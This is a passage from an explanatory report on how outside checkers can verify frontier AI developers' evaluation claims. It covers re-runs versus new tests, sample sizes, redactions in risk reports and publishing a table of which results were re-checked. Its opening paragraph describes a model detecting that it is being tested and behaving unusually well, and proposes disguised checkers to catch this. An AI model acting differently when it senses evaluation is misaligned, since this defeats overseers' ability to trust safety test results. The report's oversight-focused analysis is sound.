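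Even if the developer reported its score correctly, a re-run could produce a different one because the model detected that the checker was an outsider and behaved differently. It is more worrying if the two scores agree because the model detected that both runs were tests and behaved unusually well in each. A checker can look for these effects by repeating some tasks while posing as an ordinary user, a company employee or an outside evaluator.

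Comparing a model's success rates under two identities will reveal large differences more easily than small ones. If the true rates differ by three percentage points, the checker would need more than 4,000 independent attempts under each identity for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving the model the same tasks under both identities could reduce that number, but not if the model detects the disguise. Chiodo wants auditors to sample the model's behavior when it hasn't detected that they are observing it. Steinhardt cautions that reviewing random interactions won't let anyone anticipate new problems.

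### New tests or re-runs?

METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 without needing a re-run. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original risk report alone, but its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do such research, and months of public use had produced no credible report of it automating any key field.

Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify cleanly, and that the field most needs more and better evidence. A checker could reasonably infer from this that its money is better spent on new tests than on re-runs.

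Suppose a low score has a 5% chance of being a misstatement that hides a dangerous ability, and a separate 20% chance of coming from a test that fails to detect one. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%. A perfect re-run that confirms the score lowers this to 20%. Suppose instead that a new test would detect a dangerous ability 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger falls from 24% to about 11%. If both cost the same, the re-run would lower the chance of danger more only if the chance of misstatement were above 23%.

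This argument is strong when the checker cares about a single ability. But it leaves out what a re-run can reveal about the developer's other reports, such as a software fault that several tests share. A worse score on a new test is much harder to trace to such a fault. The 5% in the example may also depend on re-runs, since a developer that never expects one has less reason to report carefully.

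Outsiders also can't replace most of a company's evidence with their own. Buck suspects that during the riskiest period of AI development, third parties should generate only a fairly small share of the relevant facts, and companies should report the rest. If so, people who analyze AI risk will keep relying on company figures, and someone will have to check whether those figures are true, which new tests can't do.

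Developers may not act on the results of new tests. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by outsiders. It found no specific, proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk (86%). Companies may have made some changes without announcing them or crediting the evaluators. The study doesn't show that developers respond better when a re-run fails to reproduce their result, but they would find it harder to dismiss an error in their own test as a difference in method.

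A checker can often do both an exact re-run and a modified test. If installing the developer's software takes six of the eight days for a re-run, another three days might be enough to try better tools or add unseen tasks. The checker should report the two results separately so that readers can tell whether a new score reflects an error in the developer's report or a better way of bringing out the model's ability.

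### Publishing the selection

Outsiders can't judge whether a checker chose well if they see only its conclusion. Readers of METR's November assessment had this problem because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, they included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

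METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. It also noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

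Anthropic's reason is plausible, because estimates of algorithmic progress could help a competitor. Amodei has also said that the company could not redact a finding just because it was unfavorable. But readers can't check how the company applies that rule, and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

A checker can explain its selection without revealing dangerous or commercial secrets. Buck distinguishes between stating a fact that readers must take on trust and stating a conclusion while withholding the facts behind it. For example, "We re-ran five of 12 results, and two differed" is a fact, while "The developer's results are generally reliable" is a conclusion that readers can't assess without the numbers.

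The worked example could produce the following public table if the checker found errors in the tests of hacking small systems and of automated AI research. The table groups the last two results under oversight and misuse.

| Group | Results on the list | Inclusion probabilities | Re-run | Differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 4 | 18% to 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Biology | 4 | 20% to 100% | 3 | 0 |
| AI research | 2 | 14% to 38% | 1 | 1 |
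| Oversight and misuse | 2 | 14% to 24% | 0 | 0 |

Readers can see from the table that the checker repeated none of the results in the last group and only one of the four hacking results. The table contains no test questions, model answers or details of how to build a weapon. The checker can also publish its criteria, how it divides its choices between risk and chance, and how large a gap counts as a disagreement. For each disagreement, it can say whether the reported score was too high or too low, whether correcting the score changed the safeguard level, and what the developer did in response. It can leave out the exact scores if they are sensitive.

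Publishing the criteria helps a developer predict some of the risk-based picks, but every result in the worked example still has at least a 10% chance of selection. Small groups can also reveal more than the checker intended. If a group contains only two tests, a reader may guess which one failed. The checker can merge small groups, but the results will then be less detailed.

When the checker can't publish everything, it can ask a second reader to compare the public and full versions and say whether the omissions would change a reader's conclusions. METR had access to both versions of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second reader who depends on the same company for access may be reluctant to object, so a regulator is the better choice where one has the authority and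 expertise.

The contract can prevent publication of even this simple table. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing research from their work, and treated the outputs of unreleased model versions as confidential. Tests of dangerous abilities often use a version with fewer safeguards that the company never releases, so those results could stay confidential even after the public model came out. Before the first re-run, a checker should get the developer to agree that the checker may publish the table, whatever it shows. If the developer refuses, the checker can decline the work, or do it and, if the contract allows, state publicly that the developer controls what the checker may publish.
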